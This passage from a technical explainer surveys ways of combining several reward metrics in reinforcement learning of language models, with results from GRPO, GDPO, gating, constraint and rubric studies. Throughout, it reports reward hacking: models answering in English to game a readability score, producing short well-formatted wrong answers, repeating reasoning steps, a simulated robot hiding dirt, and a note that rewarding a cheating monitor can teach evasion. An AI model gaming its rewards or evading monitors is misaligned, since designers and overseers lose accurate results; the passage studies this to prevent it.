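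The translation experiments show how this can become reward hacking. Language models with about 3 billion parameters learned to translate English into easily readable Japanese, with one metric for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more. These are the results for a Llama model, where another language model judged how often the translations beat those of the untrained model:

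| Training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually avoided Japanese altogether. It answered in simple English, which scored up to 0.99 on the readability metric. The same thing happened with Chinese. The untrained Llama model failed to write Chinese in 14.7% of its translations, compared with 68.7% after GRPO and 5.6% after MO-GRPO.

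After normalisation, the readability metric still gave high scores to text in the wrong language, but the accuracy metric had enough influence to make exploiting this flaw unrewarding. When Ichihara and colleagues added a large penalty for text that wasn't Chinese, GRPO's failure rate dropped to 1.2% and its win rate rose to 71.5%, close to MO-GRPO's 74.0%. Fixing the flawed metric therefore gave most of the benefit of normalising, but the designers had to discover the flaw first.

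A third experiment paired a reward model that favours long answers with a metric that favours answers of a set length. GRPO raised the first score and lowered the second. MO-GRPO barely changed either, so the training achieved very little, but Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for metrics in direct conflict.

### Tests of GDPO

Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on three tasks. In the first, Qwen2.5 models learned to call software tools, with one metric for correct calls and another for using the required format. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It used the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. For a model twice as large, GDPO's gains were 1.7 percentage points in accuracy and 0.6 in format.

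Liu and colleagues also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation. This version distinguishes totals of 1 and 2 in the two-answer example, but after training with it, none of the test answers had the right format. They attribute the failure to unstable training. The metrics' different scales may have contributed, because correctness scores ran from −3 to 3 and format scores only from 0 to 1. For the same reason, some of GDPO's advantage on this task may come from rebalancing the metrics rather than from keeping more distinctions.

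The second task was mathematics, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words). The table gives results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems:

| Model | Accuracy before training | GRPO | GDPO | Over the limit before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
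| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

Both methods made the models' answers to these problems much shorter but less accurate, and accuracy fell less with GDPO. Across all five mathematics benchmarks and three models, the models trained with GDPO gave fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equally accurate in one, though several of the differences were under one point.

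In the coding task, a 7-billion-parameter model first trained on two metrics, the share of tests passed and length. A separate run then added a third metric, a point for code that ran without errors.

| Benchmark | GRPO: tests passed, two → three metrics | GDPO: tests passed, two → three metrics | GDPO: programs with errors, two → three metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apps | 67.2% → 68.1% | 68.3% → 67.8% | 23.5% → 18.8% |
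| CodeContests | 63.2% → 65.6% | 65.8% → 65.6% | 13.2% → 2.5% |
| Codeforces | 68.1% → 69.5% | 71.2% → 69.4% | 5.6% → 1.8% |
| Taco | 45.1% → 44.4% | 48.4% → 45.1% | 36.2% → 28.0% |

Adding the third metric reduced errors under both methods, but it nearly eliminated GDPO's lead in tests passed, which had been 1.1 to 3.3 points with two metrics. The number of tests passed fell under GDPO on all four benchmarks and rose under GRPO on three of them. GDPO kept its advantage in length and errors.

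*BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), from a group at Apple, later applied GDPO's normalisation to image captioning. It scores captions for correctness, completeness and language quality on continuous scales, and reports better results than with GRPO.

### What normalising does to the weights

Normalising each metric separately removes the scale the designers gave it. If an unsafe answer loses ten points and a clumsy one loses one point, the factor of ten disappears. The designers have to restore it by weighting the metrics after normalising them, as GDPO allows.

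Even then, the relative weight of the metrics changes from prompt to prompt. Suppose a model writes 16 answers, of which eight are correct and one is short. If each metric is normalised and the two are weighted equally, being short rather than long adds 4.0 to an answer's advantage, and being correct rather than wrong adds 1.9. On a prompt with one correct answer and eight short ones, the two figures swap. No fixed weighted sum of the metrics matches both prompts, so the designers can no longer say how much brevity counts relative to correctness.

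This favours whatever the model rarely does, which helps if the rare event is a correct answer to a hard problem. But if a checker passes only one of 16 answers and that answer is wrong, training strongly reinforces the mistake. That pass contributes 3.75 to the answer's advantage, or about 2.7 after a typical batch rescaling. If plain GRPO summed this metric with a second one that half the answers pass, the contribution would be between 1.5 and 1.8.

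Normalisation also scales up noise. Suppose four answers are equally clear, but a judge gives two of them 0.90 and the other two 0.91. After normalisation, these scores become −0.87 and 0.87, the same as if two answers had failed a yes/no test and two had passed. In a plain sum, a difference of 0.01 would hardly matter beside a full point for correctness.

Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that giving metrics equal influence can be wrong when they differ in importance or reliability. In their test with 50 options, relying almost entirely on the least noisy metric would have worked best. They also tried fixing each metric's average and spread at values estimated once from older data. This prevented reward hacking in translation about as well as normalising each group, which suggests that the metrics mainly need comparable scales. Fixed scales would keep the trade-off between metrics the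 same across prompts and avoid magnifying small differences. However, the estimates have to suit the training data, and they found that the statistics differed between types of text, which made learning unstable.

### Easy metrics come first

In the mathematics experiments, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps under both methods, and its correctness fell at first. Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on the length reward. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model exceeded the length limit on AIME. The rate changed clearly only when the weight was 0.25.

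The formula for GRPO explains part of this. On a prompt where every answer is wrong, the total rewards differ only because of the length reward. If that reward has a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0 and 0.1, but dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight and gives the same advantages as totals of 0 and 1. Hard prompts therefore train the model on length at full strength, however small the weight. GDPO applies the weights after normalising, so this does not explain its similar results.

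Liu and colleagues had more success with a gate that rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct. With GDPO, AIME accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%, but the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the weight on length also had a steadier effect with the gate in place.

A model can sometimes improve on an easy metric and a harder one at the same time. One small, unreviewed experiment from 2026 trained a model with half a billion parameters on 100 school math problems. Rewarding only format raised correct formatting from 44% to 100% but cut accuracy from 23% to 2.5%. Rewarding only accuracy raised accuracy from 26% to 34%, but correct formatting fell from 39% to 6%. A weighted sum, with 0.7 on accuracy and 0.3 on format, avoided both losses, ending with 33% accuracy and 84% correct formatting. The experiment used a single random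 seed, so the exact figures mean little, but a model can format an answer correctly without making it less accurate. Rewards for short answers and for correct answers to hard problems are more likely to conflict.

### Accuracy is not enough

A metric can rank answers perfectly and still train a policy slowly if its scores are too close together, as Razin and colleagues showed with their compressed reward. They also measured which properties of a reward model predicted the gain in true reward after one pass through the training prompts. Across six reward models, the correlation with this gain was 0.83 for reward variance, −0.40 for accuracy, and highest, at 0.94, for the average of the two. The negative correlation comes largely from the deliberately compressed model, which was perfectly accurate, so it doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful in general.

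The effect of a metric's variance depends on how the designers use the metric. If they only use it to pick the best of several finished answers, compressing the scores makes no difference, and a perfectly accurate metric is always the best choice. Training is different because the size of each update depends on the gaps between scores.

Razin and colleagues also proved that, as with shaping rewards, the best reward depends on the learner. Suppose two metrics each give a high score to a different excellent answer and the same low score to everything else. A model that sometimes produces the first answer but almost never the second will learn quickly from the first metric and extremely slowly from the second. For a different model, the reverse may be true.

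They suggest that using several reward models can make it less likely that all the scores are nearly flat. For two metrics, the variance of the sum is

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 × Cov(A, B)

where the covariance Cov(A, B) is positive if the metrics tend to rise together. Suppose a correctness check passes one answer in a thousand, which gives a variance of 0.001. Adding an unrelated format check that half the answers pass raises the variance to 0.251. The model now has something to learn from almost every prompt, but nearly all of the variance concerns format. The extra metric helps with correctness only if learning the format also makes correct answers more common.

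An added metric can also remove variance, just as adding the two mirrored functions gave nearly every string the same total.

GRPO changes these calculations because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any uniform scaling of the total reward. This division doesn't help when all the answers in a group have the same total.

### Errors that help

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which mistakes in a reward actually slow a learner down. They study a simplified policy that gives each possible answer an internal score, and a higher score means a higher probability. If the answers have nothing in common, policy-gradient training changes each score at a rate of

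probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

An answer therefore gains ground quickly if it is both common and better than average. This leads to several kinds of error:

- **Harmful:** a bad answer gets a higher reward than the best one, so training may end up there. This is the usual route to reward hacking.
- **Harmful, but less obviously:** a common bad answer gets a middling reward. The best answer still scores higher, but the policy can get stuck on the bad one along the way.
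- **Harmless:** a bad answer gets the wrong reward, but one that is still below the starting average. Training usually makes it less likely either way.
- **Harmless:** the error concerns an answer that the model almost never gives.
- **Beneficial:** a common, mediocre answer gets a reward that is too low, so the policy doesn't get stuck on it.

For example, suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and bad answers with a reward of −1 make up the remaining 79%. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.016 and the mediocre answer's at 0.284, nearly 18 times as fast. As the mediocre answer's probability approaches 100%, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the best answer loses most of its advantage. If the designers wrongly give the mediocre answer a reward of −1 as well,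 its score falls slightly while the best answer's rises at 0.020.

Shang and colleagues proved that the delay from a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. Escaping the mediocre answer takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) units of time, where p is the best answer's initial probability. With the mistaken low reward, reaching the best answer takes at most on the order of 1/p. The two exponents are close, so the proof guarantees a large relative delay only for extremely small p. Similarity between the answers also matters, because learning the mediocre answer may help if it makes the best one more likely.

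Errors on rare answers are proven harmless only for a limited period of training, and the longer that period is, the rarer the answer has to be. A rare exploit can still become common in a long training run. For example, the office robot that occasionally overturns its bin could come to do so often.

Adding a metric often gives intermediate rewards to answers that used to get nothing, because it rewards one part of a task on its own. Shang and colleagues tested this by using GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on instructions with two constraints, such as starting the response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both.

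When the model met one constraint much more often than the other at the start, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach it both. When the two constraints were about equally likely to be met at the start, both rewards tended to work. But with some pairs of unequal difficulty, the model learned both constraints quickly from half points and failed to learn from the all-or-nothing reward. The all-or-nothing reward also depends on the model sometimes meeting both constraints by chance.

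These findings do not yet provide a reliable way to choose between metrics. Shang and colleagues built a measure of accuracy that ignores errors on answers scoring below the model's current average, and compared it with ordinary accuracy across 13 reward models and four language models. The new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

### Paying for each step

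Designers have also tried to help language models with hard problems by scoring each reasoning step as well as the final answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) tested two kinds of learned reward alongside a check of the final answer. A reward model that scored only the whole solution added nothing useful, apparently because the check already supplied that information. One that scored each step provided a useful training signal but caused severe reward hacking, because the language model could get more reward by repeating steps.

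The paper proposes two remedies. The first caps high step rewards. The second bases the reward on the difference between the scores of neighbouring steps, which limits the gain from extra steps, much as potential-based shaping keeps the agent in the corridor from gaining reward by walking back and forth.

Later results have been mixed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of step reward, including judgements by a language model, rules that checked intermediate values and measures of the model's uncertainty. None gave a useful learning signal for any of three model sizes on two datasets, and even the plausible ones suited only one type of problem. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method for programming tasks that makes the reasoning reward conditional on the result of running the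 code.

### Finding the metric that blocks learning

When training on several metrics fails, the combined reward does not show which metric is responsible. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, have the agent predict the future reward from each metric separately. Adding the predictions, with their weights, gives the total that the agent tries to maximise. (Brys and colleagues' agents also kept separate estimates, but used them to choose which reward to follow.)

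MacGlashan and colleagues use these predictions to calculate each metric's *influence*, which is how much the agent's next adjustment to its action would change if they removed that metric. As with reward variance, differences between the available choices matter more than the amount of reward, so a metric can contribute a lot of reward and have almost no influence if the agent would receive about the same amount whatever it did.

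One test used a simulated two-legged robot on a course with obstacles. The robot earned reward for moving forward and lost reward for falling, with smaller terms for effort and head movement. An untrained robot falls much more often than it walks, so early in training the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for progress. The robot learned to stand still, and its expected reward from moving forward was almost zero.

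MacGlashan and colleagues then started the weight on falling at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training. In ten trials, these robots made significantly more progress early on and learned faster than robots with a constant weight. This resembles the reward curriculum that Freitag and colleagues tested, except that MacGlashan and colleagues used measurements to identify which metric to delay. The robot eventually learned to walk even with a constant weight, so in this case the change only sped up learning.

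In a simulated spacecraft landing, the same measurements showed that several metrics never had much influence and might be unnecessary. The shaping rewards for position, angle and speed had a large influence throughout, so the agent may have relied on them too heavily.

Predicting each metric separately is harder than predicting the total. A simple version of the method performed significantly worse than the standard algorithm and needed two technical changes to match it. The predictions apply only to the current policy, so they cannot be used to tell what the agent would learn if the metrics were weighted differently.

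GRPO does not learn predictions of this kind, so the influence measure does not apply directly. Designers can still use the scores they already have to record how each metric correlates with the advantage in every group. If the correlation is near 1 for format and near 0 for correctness, the model is mostly learning format, regardless of the weights the designers chose.

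## Which rule should combine the scores?

Designers also have to choose how one metric trades off against another, whichever training algorithm they use. Suppose a language model can learn one of three policies, A, B or C, and every answer is scored from 0 to 10 for accuracy and clarity:

| Rule | A: accuracy 9, clarity 1 | B: accuracy 5, clarity 4 | C: accuracy 2, clarity 8 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
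| Sum with equal weights | 10 | 9 | 10 | A and C |
| Minimum | 1 | 4 | 2 | B |
| Product | 9 | 20 | 16 | B |
| Accuracy, with clarity at least 4 | Ruled out | 5 | 2 | B |

No choice of positive weights gives B, the compromise, the highest weighted sum. If accuracy has weight w and clarity has weight 1 − w, the totals are 1 + 8w for A, 4 + w for B and 8 − 6w for C. A beats B when w is above 3/7, and C beats B when w is below 4/7, so at least one of them beats B at every w. As w rises past 0.5, the best policy changes directly from C to A.

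The other rules depend on arbitrary choices too. If the designers score accuracy out of 100 instead of 10, the minimum scores become 1, 4 and 8, and C wins under the minimum rule. This rescaling doesn't change which product is largest, but adding ten points to every score does. The products become 209, 210 and 216, and C wins again. Negative scores are a worse problem for the product rule, because two scores of −5 multiply to 25, which beats B's 20. Under the constraint rule, raising the lowest clarity score allowed from 4 to 5 also changes the winner from B to C.

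### Combining before or after averaging

The model could also choose between A and C at random for each answer. If it uses A three times in seven and C four times in seven, accuracy and clarity both average 5. This mixture matches B on accuracy and beats it on clarity, so it has a higher weighted sum. The mixture's weighted sum lies between those of A and C, so at least one of them must score as high as the mixture, and B can't have the highest weighted sum.

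With a minimum, the best choice depends on whether the designers average the scores before or after taking the minimum. If they average first, the mixture scores 5 and B scores 4. If they take the minimum for each answer and then average, the mixture scores only 1.6 and B still scores 4. Constraints also depend on whether they apply to the average or to each answer. If clarity only has to average 4, the model can reach an average accuracy of 6 by using A four times in seven and C the rest of the time. If every answer needs a clarity of at least 4, the highest accuracy it can reach is 5, by using B.

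Someone who asks a chatbot a single question gets one answer, which under the mixture is either unclear or mostly wrong, so it makes sense to combine each answer's scores before averaging across answers. The averages may be all that matters for a robot that cleans floors well on some nights and desks well on others.

### How a sum can reward the wrong behaviour

With a weighted sum, a high score on one metric can make up for a low score on another. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simple case with one hard metric, such as correctness, and one easy metric, such as brevity. Suppose guessing always produces a brief answer and is right 10% of the time, while working through the problem is right 91% of the time and produces a brief answer 10% of the time. With equal weights, guessing scores higher on average, at 1.1 points against 1.01 for working. But if correctness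 should count nine times as much as brevity, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the true value of guessing is only 0.19, against 0.83 for working.

Li and colleagues proved that an idealised version of GRPO, without sampling noise, trains a model to guess even if it starts out mostly working out its answers. The result covers any rule that treats the two metrics, correctness and brevity, alike and rewards either one alone. They attribute the failure to how the metrics are combined, since each can measure something the designers want. The weights are also wrong, because an equal sum makes brevity worth as much as correctness.

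Summing the scores gives a model that is still weak at the task plenty of learning signal, because improving any metric raises the total, but the model tends to make the easiest improvements first. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Yuan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on mathematics problems with an equally weighted sum of accuracy, format and length rewards. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had come to produce mostly short, well-formatted wrong answers, which left few correct answers to reinforce.

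Yuan and colleagues then tried changing the weights during training, giving more weight to metrics that were lagging, unstable or no longer improving. This raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average accuracy across three mathematics benchmarks from 55.9% before training to 60.7%, whereas fixed weights lowered it to 37.5%. But format compliance was 70%, compared with 94% for fixed weights, and the length score was also lower, so the more accurate model scored worse on the original equal sum. Changing the weights helped because it replaced a trade-off that the designers did not want.

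### Minimums, products and gates

If the reward is the minimum of the scores, a high score can't make up for a low one, but only the lowest metric gives a learning signal. For policy A, the reward stays the same whether accuracy rises from 9 to 10 or falls to 1. Training therefore optimizes only the clarity metric, including any flaws in how the designers measure clarity.

If the scores are multiplied, improving either metric raises the product unless the other metric's score is zero. For A, one more point of clarity adds 9 to the product, and one more point of accuracy adds 1. However, a very high score can still make up for a low one.

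When both metrics are yes/no checks, the minimum and the product are the same rule, and both reward an answer only if it passes both checks. A gate can be more lenient. Li and colleagues propose one that gives 1 point for an answer that is correct and brief, half a point for one that is correct but not brief, and nothing for a wrong answer.

They compared several rules by training two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. In one test, the added metric paid for responses under 200 tokens. In another, it was a deliberate flaw that paid for negative final answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. The table shows the share of test problems that a model solved in at least one of four attempts:

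| Reward | Brevity, 1.7B model | Brevity, 4B model | Negative answer, 1.7B model | Negative answer, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.0% | 7.6% | 14.0% | 7.6% |
| Correctness only | 48.1% | 63.4% | 48.1% | 63.4% |
| Equal sum | 13.8% | 22.0% | 2.6% | 4.1% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20.2% | 21.3% | 4.0% | 61.6% |
| Minimum | 14.2% | 21.9% | 38.7% | 5.1% |
| Constraint | 14.0% | 22.2% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
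| Gate | 45.3% | 58.1% | 49.4% | 63.2% |

The minimum failed when it combined correctness with brevity, even though it never rewards a wrong answer. Before training, only 0.6% of the smaller model's responses were both correct and short. A correct solution of more than 200 tokens received no reward, so the model could probably get reward more easily by guessing. It ended up giving nine-token responses, about one in eight of which was correct. The gate still gives half a point for a long correct solution, so the model keeps learning to solve problems. With the gate, the smaller model's responses were 33% shorter than after training on correctness alone, and the larger model's were 44% shorter.

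With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the larger model resisted the negative-answer flaw. The smaller model gave almost entirely negative answers at every weight tested on the flawed metric, from 0.1 to 0.5. On prompts where no answer is correct, a small weight does not reduce a metric's influence under GRPO, as with the length reward in Liu and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

The designers still have to decide which metric controls the gate. Li and colleagues briefly trained a model on each metric alone and chose the metric that changed the model least. Correctness changed it least every time, but the competing metrics were artificial. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that a metric that changes the model only a little may still disagree with the true reward.

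A gate gives no learning signal until the agent passes it at least occasionally, and it encourages the agent to find the easiest way to pass. *SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which describe what a program does. A verifier can prove that a program satisfies its specification, but an empty specification that allows any output also passes.

They therefore scored only the specifications that passed verification, based on the share of impossible outputs each one rejected. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, a specification might require only that the result be at least as large as every number in the list. That would allow 100 for the list 3, 1, 4, 1, 5. This specification rejects one of four test outputs and scores 0.25. Also requiring the result to be in the list raises the score to 0.75. On an unfamiliar benchmark,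 a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way produced specifications that passed verification 50% more often, in relative terms, than one trained only on examples. Its completeness score was 26% higher.

Designers can also take the minimum reward over the steps of a single answer, so that a model can't raise its score by repeating a step, as it can with a sum. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a method that replaces the sum of future step rewards with their minimum and substantially reduces reward hacking.

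### Making a sum act like "and"

*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) still sums the scores, but in a way that comes closer to requiring every score to be good. The method applies to reward models trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. In these models, the difference between two answers' scores gives the probability that a person would prefer one to the other.

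The designers choose a reference score r_ref for each metric, high enough to count as good. They then replace each raw score r with

u = log σ(r − r_ref), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

This is the logarithm of the probability that a person would prefer the answer to the reference. Adding these logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on both.

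For example, suppose one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each metric, and another has a 45% chance on one metric and 99% on the other. Relative to the references, the raw scores add up to 4.39 for both answers. The probabilities multiply to 81% for the balanced answer and 45% for the other, so the transformed sum favours the balanced answer.

The transformation also reduces the reward for improving an answer that is already good. Raising the chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 points to the raw score but only 0.009 to the transformed one. Training therefore does little to push the model toward extremely high scores, where the reward model may be unreliable.

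Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They counted an answer as a success only if a larger reward model, not used in training, scored it above the original model's median on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores, however far training had moved the model from the original. It also did better in best-of-n sampling with up to 191 answers, where over-optimisation was slight. This suggests that favouring balanced answers helps even without reward hacking.

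In separate tests with one reward at a time, models trained on raw scores learned to write more lists and to recommend seeing a doctor, lawyer or other professional. The transformation reduced both habits. But if the reference is too low, the reward levels off before the answers are good, and if it is too high, the transformation has almost no effect. The references also replace the weights, since lowering one metric's reference shifts the training towards the other metric.

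### Stopping each reward at a different point

Another approach is to use constraints to stop training on each metric when it no longer helps. An early example for language models is *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023), where RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. The paper studies composite rewards, which add up the scores from several reward models that each measure one aspect of quality. Those models can become misleading at different points in training, so no single stopping time suits them all, and weights tuned for a short run may be wrong for a longer one.

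The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write the next line of a conversation. One reward measured how closely its words matched a human-written line. The other checked whether the two lines had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for the true reward, the researchers averaged other measures of word overlap and variety. They chose these measures so that over-optimisation would occur with both rewards. The experiment therefore tests a remedy but doesn't show how common the problem is.

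When the model trained on either reward alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. Moskovitz and colleagues call the reward value at the peak a *proxy point*. They then estimated the evaluation score for combinations of the two reward values, and the best combination differed from the pair of separate proxy points. Because the rewards are correlated, training on one also changes the other, so designers need to find the proxy points jointly. Using these joint proxy points as targets gave better results than using the separate ones. The experiment tested only one pair of rewards, so it does not show how the proxy points move as the correlation changes.

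The most successful version of their algorithm works as follows:

1. The designers set a target for each reward at its joint proxy point, here 0.23 for word matching and 0.48 for intent.
2. The model trains on a weighted combination of the two rewards and a further reward for staying close to the original model.
3. The algorithm raises the weight of any reward that is below its target and lowers the weight of any reward that is above it.
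4. It repeats the last two steps throughout training.

The changing weights are called *Lagrange multipliers*. They can become negative, and then the model loses reward for exceeding a target. In another version the weights could not go below zero, so the intent score kept rising past its target, and the final result was slightly worse. A version that maximised both rewards while trying to keep them below their targets was unstable, because it rewarded what the constraints were meant to prevent.

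Both successful versions scored higher in evaluation than ordinary training with fixed weights. The comparison was reasonably fair, since finding the weights and finding the targets each took ten preliminary runs. Raising or lowering the targets by 10% made the results worse. With three times as much training, the constrained method was more stable than ordinary training, although one of its three runs broke down at about twice the usual length. Moskovitz and colleagues note that the best policy under a constraint may have to act at random, as in the mixture of A and C.

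All of these methods need a trusted evaluation to locate the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues also adjusted the targets during a single run, using occasional evaluations to search for better ones. This gave strong results with much less total training. It also beat ordinary training when they added BLEU, a measure of word overlap, as a third reward. But BLEU was already part of the evaluation in the main experiments, so if they kept the same evaluation for this test, the model was training directly on part of it.

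### Later tests of constraints

Researchers have since adapted constraints to other training methods. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) used the method with one learned reward model, repeated the search for the proxy point several times and chose the most cautious result. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) limited harmfulness and found that loosening the limit made the model more helpful but also more harmful. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) added constraints to GRPO and made the weights on the main reward and the constraints always add up to one.

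A constraint doesn't reliably protect the main goal. In Li and colleagues' comparison, an adapted version of Moskovitz's method did about as badly as the equal sum. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, including constraints and a smoothed variant of the minimum, by training models to solve mathematics problems accurately, concisely and clearly. The results depended on the model. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base, one method failed to learn and the other eight improved conciseness and clarity at the expense of accuracy. With Qwen3-1.7B-Base, only the fixed weighted sum made that trade, and seven methods improved all three qualities.

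Lu and Jiang proved that a small enough update improves a metric if the metric's covariance with the combined score is positive across the model's current answers, and worsens it if the covariance is negative. They used this result to design a method that increases a metric's weight only when its covariance with the training signal becomes too low. On a set of mathematics problems, the method reached a final accuracy of 43.5%, compared with 35.8% for fixed weights, but its accuracy had still fallen from its peak.

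*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) applies a constraint to a simulated robot on a grid of 25 squares. Four squares are dirty and one contains a bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin or hide it under a rug, and a sensor counts the squares that look clean. The added metric, which the constraint limits, counts the pieces of dirt that the robot covers or is still carrying at the end.

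| Result after training | Sensor reward only | Sensor reward and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Pieces of dirt put in the bin (out of 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Pieces of dirt covered | 2 | 0 |

The robots earned the same sensor score, but only the one trained with the cost put any dirt in the bin. In this environment, the number of pieces that disappear from the sensor's view equals the number in the bin plus the cost. A strict limit on the cost would guarantee that the sensor overstates the cleaning by no more than that limit. But designers who can measure the cost can calculate the true reward by subtraction, so they don't need a proxy.

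The experiment is weak evidence for constraints. It used a fixed penalty of 2 per unit of cost, so the reward was a weighted sum. The robot trained with the cost also had 800 practice episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. All the training used a single layout. Osei says the robot trained with the cost no longer abandoned dirt, but its recorded cost was 1. Since it covered nothing, it must still have been carrying a piece at the end. The figures for the other robot are also inconsistent, because a sensor score of 23 means three pieces had disappeared from view, but the recorded total is two.

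### Keeping a metric out of the reward

Designers can also leave a metric out of the reward and use it to check the trained agent. Because the agent gets no reward for raising this metric, a high score on it is better evidence of real improvement than a high score on a rewarded metric. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends checking language models with human judgements not used in training, prompts designed to cause failures, and safety tests.

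A metric that training did not use may still share the reward's flaws. Wang and colleagues used a larger reward model as a judge, but as in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the judge was trained on the same preference data as the rewards. For the single-reward tests, Wang and colleagues also used a general-purpose language model to compare answers, and those comparisons also showed that the transformation helped.

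A held-back metric also becomes less reliable when designers use it to choose between agents, because the regressional effect then applies to it too. If the metric's errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest score among ten equally good agents will overstate quality by about 1.5 standard deviations of the error on average. Moskovitz and colleagues' search for better targets similarly selects for the evaluation score, so designers who use this search need a separate measurement for the final check. If the metric is a monitor that detects cheating, rewarding the agent for passing it can teach the agent to avoid detection rather than stop cheating.

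Designers can also use a held-back metric to decide when to stop training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes indicators for halting training before performance collapses, without changing the proxy. Designers don't need to know the angle between the proxy and the true reward to do this, but they have to check often enough. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, accuracy fell by about two-thirds in five training steps. Checking every 50 steps would probably have revealed the drop only after it happened, and the designers would have needed an earlier saved copy of the model.

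The agent also can't learn from a metric that is left out of the reward. If the designers train the model on accuracy alone and keep clarity as a check, they may end up with policy A, and the check will show only that its answers are unclear.

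## What happens when language models are trained on many rubric criteria?

Good medical advice, essays and explanations can take many forms, so a program can't check them against one correct answer. To train language models on such tasks, designers often use a *rubric*, a list of separately graded criteria for each prompt. A rubric can contain dozens of criteria, and another language model, the *judge*, grades each response against them.

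### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes something to avoid. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, and the judge decides which criteria hold for each answer. In the usual version, the reward is the share of the available weight that an answer earns:

reward = (weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

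Negative weights count by their size. GRPO or a similar algorithm then trains the model on these rewards.

Suppose a parent writes that a baby has a fever. Clear advice on when to go to hospital has a weight of 5, recommending aspirin has a weight of −3, and six minor points, such as mentioning fluids, have a weight of 1 each. A short answer that gives only the hospital advice scores (5 + 3)/14 = 0.57, where the 3 is credit for not recommending aspirin. An answer that makes all six minor points but leaves out the hospital advice scores (6 + 3)/14 = 0.64.

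Gunjal, Wang and colleagues used rubrics this way in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and coding. Unlike a single overall rating, a rubric shows which requirements an answer met. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports gains from rubric rewards in medicine, science, writing and dialogue. Copies of Qwen3-4B, each trained in one of these areas, averaged 45.6 across seven benchmarks, up from 39.2 before training. For Qwen3-8B, the average rose from 44.0 to 50.4. But Qwen3-4B's score on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, fell from 65.2 to 62.6.

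### When the judge credits criteria that an answer does not meet

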